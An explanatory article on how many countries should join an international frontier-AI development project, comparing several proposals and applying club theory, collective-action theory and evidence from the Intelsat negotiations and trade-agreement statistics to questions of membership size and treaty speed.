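# How Many Countries Should Join an International AI Project: Negotiation Speed, Decision Costs and Export Controls

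## What an international AI project is and who would belong to it

An international AI project is a body that several governments own or oversee and that itself develops advanced AI. Researchers have been proposing such bodies for several years, usually based on an older joint venture between states, either CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, or Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Governments would pool money, chips and researchers to build systems that today come from a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese. The proposals differ on which governments should take part, and how many. One starts with nine states, another excludes the United States, and another invites every country in the world.

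The project's day-to-day work would be much the same as that of OpenAI or Anthropic. Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield describes the steps in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The states agree on funding, sites and private partners. They promise to buy the next generation of AI chips in advance, because other customers will already have ordered the current one. They assemble the chips into a computing cluster and train a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable yet built. Then they decide who may use it. The project could keep the model on its own machines and let people in member countries send it requests, or it could give the model weights to licensed firms and agencies in each country. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and the model's architecture can run the model. If the first model turns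 out well, the members pay for a bigger cluster and repeat the process, which Belfield estimates would happen every one to two years.

### How it differs from other international bodies

Governments already cooperate on AI without developing it jointly, and Belfield outlines several such arrangements alongside his project. His International AI Agency would be a regulator. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, it would write safeguards and check that countries follow them, but it would not train AI models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a safety-research network of government bodies that test models built by companies. His Secure Chips Agreement would be a supply-chain pact in which the countries that make the most advanced chips refuse to sell them to states without certified AI rules. The United States leads a looser pact on the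 chip and AI supply chain, Pax Silica, and announced an expansion of it in June 2026 (Combs, 2026, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*).

Who should belong depends on what the project does. A regulator gains from almost every state that joins, since each one brings more laboratories under the rules. A supply-chain pact needs only the few countries that control the bottlenecks. A project that builds frontier models gives its members something valuable and possibly dangerous. Each new member brings resources but also adds a place from which the model weights could leak.

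As of early December 2026, no intergovernmental body trains frontier models. The nearest thing to one is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched on 2 December, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It combines public computing capacity with private investment in a joint research laboratory. The laboratory is a non-profit, and private partners have committed €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start to work on frontier models in the second quarter of 2027.

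EFAI's opening budget is small for its purpose. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that a leading computing cluster would cost $10.8 billion in 2027, roughly ten times that budget, and cites other, far higher forecasts. EFAI can also use public supercomputers, but it would need to develop frontier AI more cheaply than the big companies have.

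Other recent ventures do not build models. In November 2026, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden set up an AI defence centre to share best practices and anticipate advances in AI, according to The Express Tribune's *Germany, Italy, Poland, Sweden join France to set up international AI defense* (2026). Rose's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that the G7 governments had pitched a "trusted partnership" to the heads of AI companies that June. The governments wanted a share in frontier models that the companies would keep building.

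### Four proposals and their members

Four plans cover most of the range of proposals. Belfield's is a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes Intelsat for AGI, a US-led project with nine founding members. Founding members negotiate the original agreement and usually hold fuller rights than states that join later. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do, and do it more cheaply. Abecassis and colleagues, including several researchers at Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that are strong in AI but lack the scale to stay at the frontier alone. The oldest plan, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), proposes a global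 project.

| Proposal | Size at the start | Who is in | Who is out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied Public-Private Partnership (Belfield) | No fixed number; nine likely states | US, UK, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, and European allies such as the Netherlands and France; leading AI and chip companies | China and other adversaries |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Nine founding members | US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany | China and Taiwan as founders, though both could join later |
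| Bridge-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | No fixed list | Mid-sized states with AI talent, data and computing capacity | US and China |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | An initial coalition, then open to all | Any state that signs, with the US and China as possible champions | Nobody in principle |

Belfield wants allies in the project partly for their money and partly because they have things the United States lacks. ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan are key to chip production, and Britain and Canada have researchers and have long shared intelligence with the United States. He also thinks a joint project would frighten rivals less than a national one, because a leader who first had to persuade several allied governments and a group of companies would find it much harder to plan a surprise attack with advanced AI in secret.

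Belfield excludes China from his proposed project because he considers the risk of espionage and theft unacceptably high. For the same reason, he prefers the F-35 fighter programme to CERN as a model. CERN can admit rivals because its physics has little military use. He ranks his allied project against a private one and a purely national one on seven properties. The allied project comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and coming last on feasibility is a serious weakness in a plan that depends on governments agreeing to it.

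Intelsat for AGI proposes nine founders. Seven are also on Belfield's list of likely members, and the other two, New Zealand and Germany, take the places of Taiwan and France. Forethought picks the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. It picks the other four because they are essential to making advanced chips, which gives them what Forethought calls "hard power" over AI development. Taiwan's role in chipmaking should put it near the top of the list, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will eventually join. It leaves China out because it presumes the United States would refuse to have China as a founder.

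Forethought admits that the group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international control over AGI. Even then, the United States would hold 52% of the votes. The note is labelled "work-in-progress", with a warning that many of the specifics are surely wrong, and its author does not currently plan to continue this line of research. It gives the four chip-making countries only as examples in one place, but as a fixed list in the draft treaty at the end. The figure of nine countries is a best guess about what Washington might accept, not the result of a calculation.

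The bridge-power plan starts from the opposite worry, that a mid-sized country relying on American or Chinese models can lose access to them whenever the supplier chooses. A country that limits its use of them to avoid this risk falls behind economically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues put the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. They argue that mid-sized countries could build competitive models of their own by pooling computing capacity, researchers and data. Belfield had also considered an alliance without the United States, but as a second-best option, useful mainly as a bargaining threat to make the United States include its allies properly.

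Some of the blueprint's evidence is weaker than it first looks. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes a Canadian who has spent a whole career in California, so it shows how many people the partnership might attract back but is a poor guide to how many it could hire right away. The plan also assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of which American companies sell, so the United States could stop the work even though it would have no vote. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes the more modest claim that no middle power can match the two leaders alone, but that by allying they can keep a meaningful degree of technological choice.

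EFAI resembles the bridge-power design more than any of the others, and two of its members, Germany and the Netherlands, are also on Forethought's list of founders. The two memberships could conflict, because the draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI requires members to get the organisation's approval before training any model with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). Germany and the Netherlands would then need a US-led body's permission before their European laboratory trained a model above that threshold.

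MAGIC needs a wide membership because it would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all large training runs elsewhere. If only some countries adopted the ban, developers might move to the others. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Forethought's and well below the 2 × 10²⁵ that Belfield gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They also argue that gaining a say and a share of the benefits would give states that would otherwise be spectators a reason to sign.

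They concede that broad inclusion conflicts with security, and answer that many countries could join the ban while only a few took part in the most sensitive research. They set aside whether the plan is politically possible. They suggest it might begin with national bans in the United States and a small group of other countries, which would later grow into a treaty. So even the global proposal probably starts with a few states.

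In 2025, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed an open global investment model, which has no state membership. One or more companies would develop AGI under the rules of a host government, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares. China could invest too, perhaps with a cap on any one country's stake. Bostrom argues that laws, courts and powerful owners already protect property rights, while a new intergovernmental body would have to earn its authority, possibly in very little time. Influence would depend on wealth, so poor countries would have little say, though he argues that they would have even less in a purely American government project. The host government would keep its power to regulate the companies, so shareholders abroad would depend on its good faith.

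### The argument for few founders

A project with member states would most likely begin with a treaty, a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. A state's representative signs the treaty to endorse its final text, usually without yet binding the state. The state later ratifies the treaty, formally consenting to be bound, often after a vote in its parliament. The treaty enters into force when it starts to bind the states that have consented, typically once a set number have done so.

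*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, Forethought, March 2025) gives three reasons for a small founding group. A smaller group is likely to finish negotiating sooner. It also has lower decision costs, meaning that it spends less time and effort on each decision once the project is running. A larger group might face more legal limits on sharing technical information among its members, under export controls (national rules on sending sensitive goods and knowledge abroad) or similar laws.

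The paper's evidence for the first part is Intelsat. The United States chose to negotiate with a small number of allies to move quickly, and the founders signed an interim agreement in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the law that started the process. This is only one case, from an industry in which the leading state had an overwhelming technical advantage. The paper covers the other two parts in only a few lines.

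Negotiating time and the effort of reaching decisions plausibly rise with the number of members, whoever they are. The third part, legal limits on information, depends much more on which countries join. Hadshar and MacAskill expect fewer problems of trust and information sharing if only the Five Eyes countries take part. A project of five close allies might therefore share its work more freely than a project of only the United States and China.

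All three parts concern feasibility, and Hadshar and MacAskill do not claim that a small group would govern AGI better. They write that wider membership is preferable for representation, particularly if the arrangement lasts a very long time, but that narrower membership is "far more feasible, especially from a military perspective". They also concede the main counter-argument, that including China and other competitors could reduce international racing and the risk of war. Belfield's account of a rival's choices lends some support to this point. He writes that a state that cannot win the race to advanced AI can accept American dominance, strike a deal, or threaten to escalate, through measures ranging from sanctions and cyberattacks to military strikes.

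Forethought's 2026 note similarly concedes that a project under the United Nations would be more legitimate than its own proposal and more likely to include China. But a UN project would be harder to bring about, would involve more concessions to authoritarian governments, and could stall in the Security Council. Hadshar and MacAskill suggest negotiating first with a few founders who get full access to the technology, and later offering a wider group of countries membership with less access. That would ease the racing problem only if China were willing to accept the more limited membership.

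## When one more member is worth its cost

Each country that joins an international AI project pays part of the cost but also causes the other members some trouble. James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) explains how a group should weigh the two. At the time, economists had models for private goods and pure public goods. One person's use of a private good, such as a haircut, leaves none of it for anyone else, while a pure public good, such as the ozone layer, serves everyone, and an extra user takes nothing from the rest. Most things that people share fall in between. Each family pays less for a swimming pool when ten families share it, but if too many join, the pool becomes too crowded to swim in. Economists now call such things club goods. Members share them and can keep outsiders out, but eventually get in one another's way as more people join.

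Buchanan treats the size of the group as something its members choose, like the size of the swimming pool they share. A newcomer lowers everyone's dues but makes the pool more crowded, so members should keep admitting people until the saving from the next one equals what they would pay to avoid the extra crowding. Buchanan writes this as u_N/u_r = f_N/f_r, where u_N/u_r is the value in money that a member puts on having one more person in the group (usually negative) and f_N/f_r is the change that person makes to the member's bill (also usually negative). The best group for a purely private good is one person, while every finite group is too small for a pure public good, because one more person would take nothing away from the others and would presumably pay something.

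Buchanan notes that the theory covers only people who join for the good itself, not for the company of other members, but states often join international bodies for prestige or to please an ally. The theory also counts only members' costs and benefits, so it leaves out any harm to countries outside the club.

### What gets crowded in an AI project

A trained model is close to a pure public good among those who have it. Its weights are a file, and a copy running in Ottawa does not slow down a copy in Tokyo. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, classify trained models, data and algorithms as non-rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. If members shared only the model, Buchanan's reasoning would imply admitting every country willing to pay anything.

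But members also share the chips that run the model, and a chip working on one country's request cannot work on another's at the same time. A newcomer's fee can pay for more chips, which partly relieves the crowding, unless other customers have already ordered the whole current generation, as Belfield expects. Chips also make it possible to exclude members, because, as Sastry and colleagues point out, an owner can count hardware and deny people the use of it, which is much harder to do with a model. A project can cut off a member that stops paying if it keeps the weights on its own machines, but it largely gives up that option if it hands the weights to agencies in every member country.

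Voting shares add up to 100%, so a newcomer's share has to come from existing members, however much money it brings. Extra voters also raise the decision costs that Buchanan analysed in separate work with Gordon Tullock. Each newcomer makes secrecy harder to keep. A government that wants a military or commercial lead also gains less from a model that twenty states have than from one that five have, even though the file is identical. The case for a small project therefore rests on votes, secrecy and the wish to stay ahead, and hardly at all on the model itself.

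### A worked example

Suppose a project costs C, its n members split the bill equally, and each member adds a burden d to every member (itself included, to keep the algebra simple). Each member then bears

C/n + dn.

As the group grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at n = √(C/d).

The figures below are purely illustrative, with amounts in billions of dollars. They set C at 1,000 and compare two values of d.

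| Members | Share of the bill | Total per member if d = 10 | Total per member if d = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 250 | 212.5 |
| 10 | 100 | **200** | 125 |
| 20 | 50 | 250 | **100** |
| 40 | 25 | 425 | 125 |

If d is $10 billion, the best size is 10 members. The tenth member saves each of the other nine about $11.1 billion and costs each of them $10 billion, so adding it is slightly better than stopping at nine. An eleventh would save each existing member only $9.1 billion and still cost each of them $10 billion. If d is $2.5 billion, the best size is 20 members.

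Nobody has measured d for an AI project, and doing so would be hard because it requires putting a single dollar value on delay, leaks and lost advantage. The formula still shows that the best size depends only on the ratio of C to d. The $10.8 billion cluster that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2027 would also justify ten members if d were $108 million, but if d were $10 billion, a state would do better alone. Because the best size grows with the square root of this ratio, cutting d to a quarter only doubles it.

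The cost curve is also fairly flat near its lowest point. With d at $10 billion, a group of seven costs each member about $213 billion and a group of fourteen about $211 billion, against a minimum of $200 billion. A government might use a calculation like this to see that five or fifteen members is better than fifty, but it couldn't use it to decide whether Forethought's group should have twelve founders instead of nine.

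Treating C as fixed is a simplification, because more members would probably build a larger cluster, which would in turn justify more members. But doubling C only raises the best group size from 10 to about 14. Buchanan solved for group size and facility size together, as Essential Scholars (2023) explains.

Countries also differ far more than the families around Buchanan's pool, whom he assumed to be identical, so it makes more sense to do the calculation for each country separately. An eleventh member that imposes the usual burden of $10 billion on each of the ten incumbents costs them $100 billion in total, so they gain only if it brings more than that in money, chips or expertise. If the incumbents trust a country so little that its presence costs each of them $50 billion, it would have to bring more than $500 billion, which is half the price of the project. The Netherlands could easily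 bring enough to justify its membership because of its chip-making machines, while China might not, despite being much richer.

### When one state pays half

Equal sharing is the least realistic assumption in the example. Forethought would give the United States 52% of the votes, and a state with that much control would probably pay about half the bill. Suppose it pays exactly half and d is $10 billion.

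The leading state now pays $500 billion however many others join. Each new member adds $10 billion to the leading state's costs and saves it nothing, so on cost alone it wants a single partner. The other members split the remaining $500 billion, and their costs are lowest when the project has eight members in all. The average cost per member is still lowest at ten. Because no single size is best for everyone, a dispute over how many countries to admit also becomes a dispute over who pays.

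Compensation could fix this. When a third state joins, the existing junior partner saves $250 billion in dues while the leader loses $10 billion, so the partner could cover the leader's loss with 4% of its savings. The leader's share could also fall with each new member. According to the retrospective article *James Buchanan*, Buchanan developed the concept of clubs so that each member could be charged a separate price, equal to exactly what it wanted to pay. But governments have an obvious reason to understate that amount, since it would set their price.

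The leader may also want partners for their chip industries or their political support, neither of which appears in C/n + dn.

### When members want different things

Crowding limits a club's size even when its members agree, but disagreement can limit it too, as Alesina, Angeloni and Etro show in *International Unions* (2005). In their model, countries form a union because each one's public spending benefits the others, but the union sets one policy for all members, at the level the median member prefers. A country joins if it gains more from the others' spending than it loses by giving up its own choice. The members therefore have similar preferences, and stronger spillovers between countries support a union at least as large as weaker ones would.

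A majority will admit a single newcomer only if its vote would barely move the median position, even when the newcomer would bring benefits to every member. Two applicants from opposite sides of the median can easily join together because their effects on it cancel out. If admission must be unanimous, the member whose preferences are furthest from the applicant's decides. Alesina and colleagues suggest admitting members without votes as one way to make enlargement easier.

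They also find that a union committed in advance to a narrow list of tasks attracts at least as many members as one that leaves its powers open, and that a majority of members prefer the commitment. Without it, the median member extends the union's powers once the union exists, and countries that foresee this stay away.

An AI project fits part of this model well. It can train only one flagship model at a time under one set of safety rules, so members with different views on risk would have to accept a common policy. The result about narrow tasks also applies, because some countries willing to share a computing cluster might refuse Forethought's condition that they seek approval for their own large training runs.

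Alesina and colleagues assume countries of equal size with one vote each, which is a poor fit for Forethought's plan. Under that plan, the United States would decide every simple-majority question by itself, and no new member could change the policy while the United States kept its majority. It would therefore have less reason to fear a diverse membership than their model implies. The smaller states would have to decide whether they could accept American policy.

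### Benefits that reach outsiders

The project can sell access to the model to members and refuse it to others. But most proposals also promise less racing and a lower risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, which would also benefit countries that stay out and pay nothing. The theory of collective action, rather than club theory, applies to these shared benefits, and it predicts worse results for large groups.

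In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson examined when a self-interested member of a group would pay for a good that it would benefit from whether or not it paid. If the good is worth V to the whole group and one member receives a fraction F of that value, the member will provide it alone when F × V exceeds the cost. For example, if a safer path to advanced AI is worth $3,000 billion to a group of states and costs $1,000 billion, a state that receives half the benefit gains $1,500 billion and would pay the full cost. If ten states share the benefit equally, each gains $300 billion and none would pay for it alone. Small groups, and groups with one very large member, therefore have the best chance of getting the good. Even they will probably get too little of it, because the state that pays will stop when further spending would cost it more than it gains, even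 if the other states would still benefit.

Olson and Zeckhauser applied the idea to states in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966). They concluded that alliances spend less than would be best for their members, and that larger members carry more than their proportional share. Data from NATO and the United Nations supported both conclusions. Zeckhauser later saw the same pattern in the oil cartel OPEC, where Saudi Arabia, the biggest producer, had to cut output disproportionately to keep prices up. An AI project could discipline its members better than these bodies by withholding access to the model, but the United States should still expect the others to rely on it for the safety benefit.

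Treaties add a further difficulty because no court or police force makes states join them. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that self-enforcing agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) proves that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, where what counts as small depends on the problem.

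One of his examples has five identical countries. A country that cooperates pays 4 and produces a benefit of 3 for every country, including itself. If all five cooperated, each would have a net gain of 11. In the model, only two sign. They get 2 each, while the three outsiders get 6 each without cooperating. A third country that joined would see its own payoff drop from 6 to 5, so it stays out. Neither signatory leaves, because the other would then stop cooperating and both would get 0.

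Larger groups fail because their threats aren't credible. Members deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating themselves, but the more members there are, the more they would lose by carrying out the threat. A country considering cheating knows they would rather renegotiate. Large agreements can hold when there is little to gain. If each country's cooperation costs it 149 and gives every country a benefit of 1, as many as 150 countries can keep cooperating, but each ends up only 1 better off than if none cooperated.

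The economist William Nordhaus found the same pattern in climate policy and called it the "small coalition paradox". In the simple model in *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015), ten identical countries split into five pairs, and the average carbon price reaches only a fifth of the efficient level. The pairs do not merge into larger groups because each new member raises the agreed price further above what any country would choose alone, which makes leaving more tempting.

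Nordhaus's remedy is to penalise outsiders. Members agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that do not join. With a 2% tariff, the United States would lose about $10 billion a year if it alone stayed out. In his calculations, fairly low tariffs produce high participation as long as the target carbon price is no more than $50 a ton.

Penalties work less well when the club is small. Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, estimates that a conventional club of only the United States and the European Union would raise the world's emission cuts from 7% to 9% of the efficient level. Iverson also reports a newer model by other economists in which a core of the United States, the European Union and China supports cuts of 68% of that level, though that result assumes every country ends up taking part.

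How well the club model fits AI depends on the project. Nordhaus lists four conditions for a successful club: the members have something to share, each gains from belonging, they can exclude or penalise outsiders cheaply, and none wants to leave. An AI project has something to share, and it can exclude outsiders while its weights stay secure. It is weakest on the last condition because members may want to leave, especially the United States, whose companies already build frontier models without a treaty.

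Barrett's result poses the greatest problem for MAGIC, because a worldwide ban on large training runs benefits countries whether or not they obey it. Access to MAGIC's models would reward countries for signing, and the obvious penalty for staying out would be a refusal to sell them chips, as in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. Unlike Nordhaus's tariff, which benefits the countries that impose it, a chip ban costs the sellers money, so they have a continuing reason to relax it.

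Economists also disagree about whether members should pay one another to join or stay, which bears on the compensation in the worked example. Nordhaus thinks free bargaining over the gains makes a coalition unstable. If three countries split a surplus of 300 equally, any two of them can agree on 110 each and leave the third with 80, and the new deal is as easy to break as the old one. The modelling study *Side payments* finds instead that one or two large emitters could start a club and enlarge it with payments, if the global benefits of cutting emissions are at least about three times the costs. The payments work because countries differ so much. Countries also differ greatly in AI, where the United States is far ahead, so this result may be more relevant than Nordhaus's argument. But nobody knows the benefit-cost ratio of an international AI project even roughly.

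### Reasons to restrict membership or open it

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal assume that states design institutions to serve their own interests, care enough about the future to cooperate, find negotiation costly and dislike risk. They argue informally, without proof, for three conjectures about when states restrict membership.

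They expect restricted membership where members have strong incentives to cheat, since a club can reserve its benefits for those who keep the rules. They also expect it where states are unsure of one another's intentions. A demanding entry requirement then works as a test, because a state that plans to break the rules will not want to make the effort to meet it. NATO, for example, requires applicants to bring their armed forces up to an agreed standard. The third conjecture is that a wider group can help when states quarrel over who gains most, because adding members makes a contest between two rivals less zero-sum and creates more possible trades.

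All three problems are severe in an AI project. A member could secretly train its own model or pass the weights on, governments cannot be sure what their partners want advanced AI for, and the division of the gains could decide which states are powerful for decades. The first two problems are reasons for a small club with strict entry requirements, and the third is a reason for a large one. The conjectures do not show which reasons are stronger, because each describes the effect of one problem with everything else held constant.

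Koremenos and her colleagues also distinguish the states whose actions affect the outcome from those that become members. Negotiators choose the members but have much less control over whose actions matter. China's decisions, for example, will affect what the project can achieve even if China never joins.

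## How the number of parties affects the time a treaty takes

The main practical argument for a club with few founders is that they would agree on terms sooner, and the club cannot share anything until they do. If Belfield is right that the project would train a new model every one to two years, a treaty that takes four years would arrive two to four model generations late.

### Why more parties might mean more delay

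Adding states to a negotiation increases the number of pairs that may have differences to settle. A group of n states contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so nine states have 36 pairs and thirty have 435. The number of pairs exaggerates the extra work, because diplomats usually negotiate over a single draft instead of working through the pairs one at a time, and many pairs have nothing to disagree about.

A treaty that needs everyone's agreement also lets each state hold out for better terms. If each state has a 5% chance of holding out, independently of the others, the chance that none does is 63% with nine states and 21% with thirty. In practice, a state is more likely to hold out if the others can't go ahead without it, so it matters which states join as well as how many.

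After signing, a treaty that every signatory must ratify cannot take effect until the slowest has done so. Suppose each state takes 12 months on average to ratify, and a state that has not yet ratified is equally likely to do so in any month. The treaty would then take an average of 34 months to enter into force with nine signatories, and 48 months with thirty. If only two thirds of them had to ratify, the averages would fall to 12 and 13 months. Lowering the number of ratifications required can therefore remove nearly all the delay that extra signatories cause at this stage.

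Negotiators can also reduce the delay at the bargaining stage. Several states can form a bloc and negotiate as one party, although they first have to agree among themselves. A dominant state can write the draft and leave the others to ask for changes. The parties can also sign an interim agreement that lets the new body start work and leaves disputed terms to a later, definitive treaty.

James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) helps explain why deferral works. In his model, states first bargain over a deal and then have to resist the temptation to cheat on it. States that care more about the future find it easier to keep a deal, because by cheating they would lose a long and valuable relationship. But they also have more reason to bargain hard, because they will have to live with the terms for a long time. An interim agreement makes bad terms less harmful,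 so states have less to gain by holding out.

Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) studied a random sample of agreements on many subjects in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* Agreements with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as those with an end date or a short expected life. Some of that difference may exist because states choose short terms for easier subjects.

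### Intelsat's first agreement

Governments negotiated Intelsat twice, first with a few parties and then with many, which makes it an unusually useful case.

Within a month of the Communications Satellite Act of August 1962, the United States had ruled out involving either the United Nations or developing countries in the negotiations. Forethought gives three reasons. Washington feared that the Soviet Union would stall UN talks. It wanted weighted voting, while developing countries would probably insist on one vote per country. It also expected most of the opposition to come from European governments with colonial cable and radio networks to protect, and it wanted to deal with them directly.

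These reasons mostly concern which countries would take part and have little to do with how many. The United States even enlarged the group when that suited it, insisting that Canada, Japan and Australia join as a counterweight to the Europeans.

The interim agreement came two years after the Act, but governments spent much less time than that negotiating it. According to Doyle's *International Satellite Communications and the Law* (1965), the "difficult and delicate" talks ran from late 1963 through the spring of 1964. In February 1964, American and Canadian officials met the European Conference on Satellite Communications, a group of 22 governments, in Rome. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* said that this meeting was "not a negotiation" and that the Americans had no authority to agree to anything. A US delegation was due back in Europe on 6 April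 to negotiate. Seventeen delegations then met in Washington on 21 July and finished the text in four days, about five and a half months after the Rome meeting and three and a half months after the April talks.

The United States caused much of the earlier delay. When Congress passed the Act, the US government had given little thought to how an international organisation would work. Then Comsat, the private company set up under the Act to represent the United States, held up the talks in early 1964 because it was preparing to sell shares.

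Comsat also wanted to negotiate with European governments one by one, or at most a few at a time. The State Department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, described the dispute in his *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* (1964). The Europeans refused and wrote in a letter that they were "determined to negotiate in common". A British official told the Americans that the British and French governments considered the political stake "enormous". Nine days after the Europeans' letter, Chayes announced that a delegation would come.

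Forethought concludes that talks with a European bloc were faster than separate talks and better for the United States on the whole. Comsat evidently disagreed at the time, with some reason, because the Europeans had united to increase their bargaining power. But the bloc made the negotiation much simpler. Thirteen of the 17 delegations in Washington were European, so counting the Europeans as one party reduces the number of parties from 17 to five and the number of pairs of parties from 136 to 10.

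The United States could also largely set the terms. It was the only country that had launched communications satellites, and the State Department thought Europe was many years from launching a competing system. The Europeans considered threatening to build one, but realised that their technology wasn't good enough. American officials already had a draft agreement for the Rome meeting. They dealt with the Soviet Union separately and later. In February 1964, Moscow accepted a long-standing offer of talks, and Chayes recommended holding them in June, by which time the European negotiations would be too far along for Soviet participation to pose much risk.

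The United States accepted less influence later in return for favourable terms at the start. The position paper said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the system's early years. It predicted that the Europeans would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in exchange for letting Comsat manage the interim one. This was a good trade for Washington, which cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite. The Europeans could accept it because everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position in the next negotiation.

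The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, published by the UK Foreign Office in 1966, gave the United States 61% of the votes. It also provided for a conference on definitive terms, which the parties hoped would be in force by 1 January 1970. To take effect, the agreement needed only two governments to sign without reserving the right to approve it later. Eleven states signed on 20 August 1964, and it took effect the same day.

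This rule saved a lot of time. Austria, one of the 19 states named in the agreement, did not notify its approval until September 1965. If all 19 had needed to approve the agreement first, it would not have been in force when Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965. The agreement was also open to any member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, and more than forty governments signed it within six months. Most of these states joined without having slowed the drafting.

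### Intelsat's second agreement

The conference on definitive terms opened in Washington on 24 February 1969 and began by settling its agenda and rules. According to Forethought, a preparatory committee then met three times that year just to reduce the number of competing proposals. At a second conference in early 1970, Japan and Australia offered a promising compromise, and a working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft. A third conference agreed the text in May 1971, and states could sign it from August. Two thirds of the members had signed by December 1972, and the treaty took effect in February 1973, three years after the original target.

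Katkin says in *Communication Breakdown?* that 85 nations formed the definitive organisation, five times as many as sent delegations to the 1964 conference. Observers also attended the opening session of the INTELSAT Conference, whose *List of Documents* (1969) includes a statement by a Soviet observer.

A fair comparison of the two negotiations must time both from the same stage. The United States had begun preparing for the second by October 1967, the date of a paper on definitive arrangements in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*.

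| Stage | Interim agreement | Definitive agreement |
|---|---|---|
| American preparation under way | August 1962 | October 1967 |
| First main meeting of governments | February 1964 | February 1969 |
| Text agreed | July 1964 | May 1971 |
| Entry into force | August 1964 | February 1973 |
| First main meeting to agreed text | 5½ months | 27 months |
| Agreed text to entry into force | 1 month | 21 months |

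Measured from the first main meeting, the second agreement took about 42 months longer than the first. About half of the difference came from longer bargaining and half from a longer wait after the text was ready. The split is about the same if both agreements are measured from the start of American preparation. Measuring the first from the 1962 Act and the second from the 1969 conference would make the bargaining periods look almost equal, at 23 and 27 months, but it would include preparation time only for the first.

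The wait after May 1971 came mostly from requiring two thirds of the members to join before the treaty took effect. In 1964, two governments had been enough. A large group could have chosen a lower threshold, so the wait is little evidence of how the number of parties affects the time a treaty takes.

That leaves 21 or 22 months of extra bargaining, but other things had changed besides the number of parties. In an interview for the COMSAT History Project, a participant described the central issue as whether and how to internationalise an organisation that had been "very much a creature of the United States". That was harder to settle than how to start the organisation, and this time the agreement would be permanent. There was also less urgency. The interim agreement stayed in force until the new one replaced it, and the United States wanted to keep it as long as possible because its terms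 were so favourable.

Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a few parties can move quickly when they have a dominant leader, temporary terms and an easy rule on entry into force, but it doesn't show how much of the speed came from having few parties.

Inmarsat, a similar organisation for ships, had no such head start. According to SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, experts negotiated a draft from 1972 to 1974. A conference in 1975 failed to reconcile the members' views, and governments had to meet again in February 1976.

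### Evidence from larger samples

Statistical studies can isolate the effect of the number of parties better than a single case can, although most of the useful ones cover trade agreements. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), analysed 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took an average of 28 months to negotiate. Their model estimates how various factors change the rate at which unfinished talks reach a deal.

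The coefficient on the logarithm of the number of partners is −0.642, so doubling the number of partners multiplies the rate at which talks conclude by 2^−0.642, or 0.64. Going from nine partners to thirty multiplies it by 0.46, which means that at any given point, talks among thirty countries would be a bit less than half as likely to conclude as talks among nine.

The rate is also half as high when the partners come from more than one region, which is about the same effect as tripling their number. Forethought's nine founders are spread across North America, Europe, Asia and Oceania, so they would face this disadvantage despite being few.

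The result is weaker evidence about groups of nine or thirty than it appears. Many trade deals have only two parties, and these conclude much faster than the rest. When Moser and Rose account separately for two-party deals, the coefficient on the number of parties falls to −0.53 and its standard error rises from 0.13 to 0.32, so it is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Much of the evidence therefore concerns the difference between two parties and more than two. The sample also contains only agreements that countries eventually signed, so it understates the difficulties of large groups if they fail to reach agreement more often.

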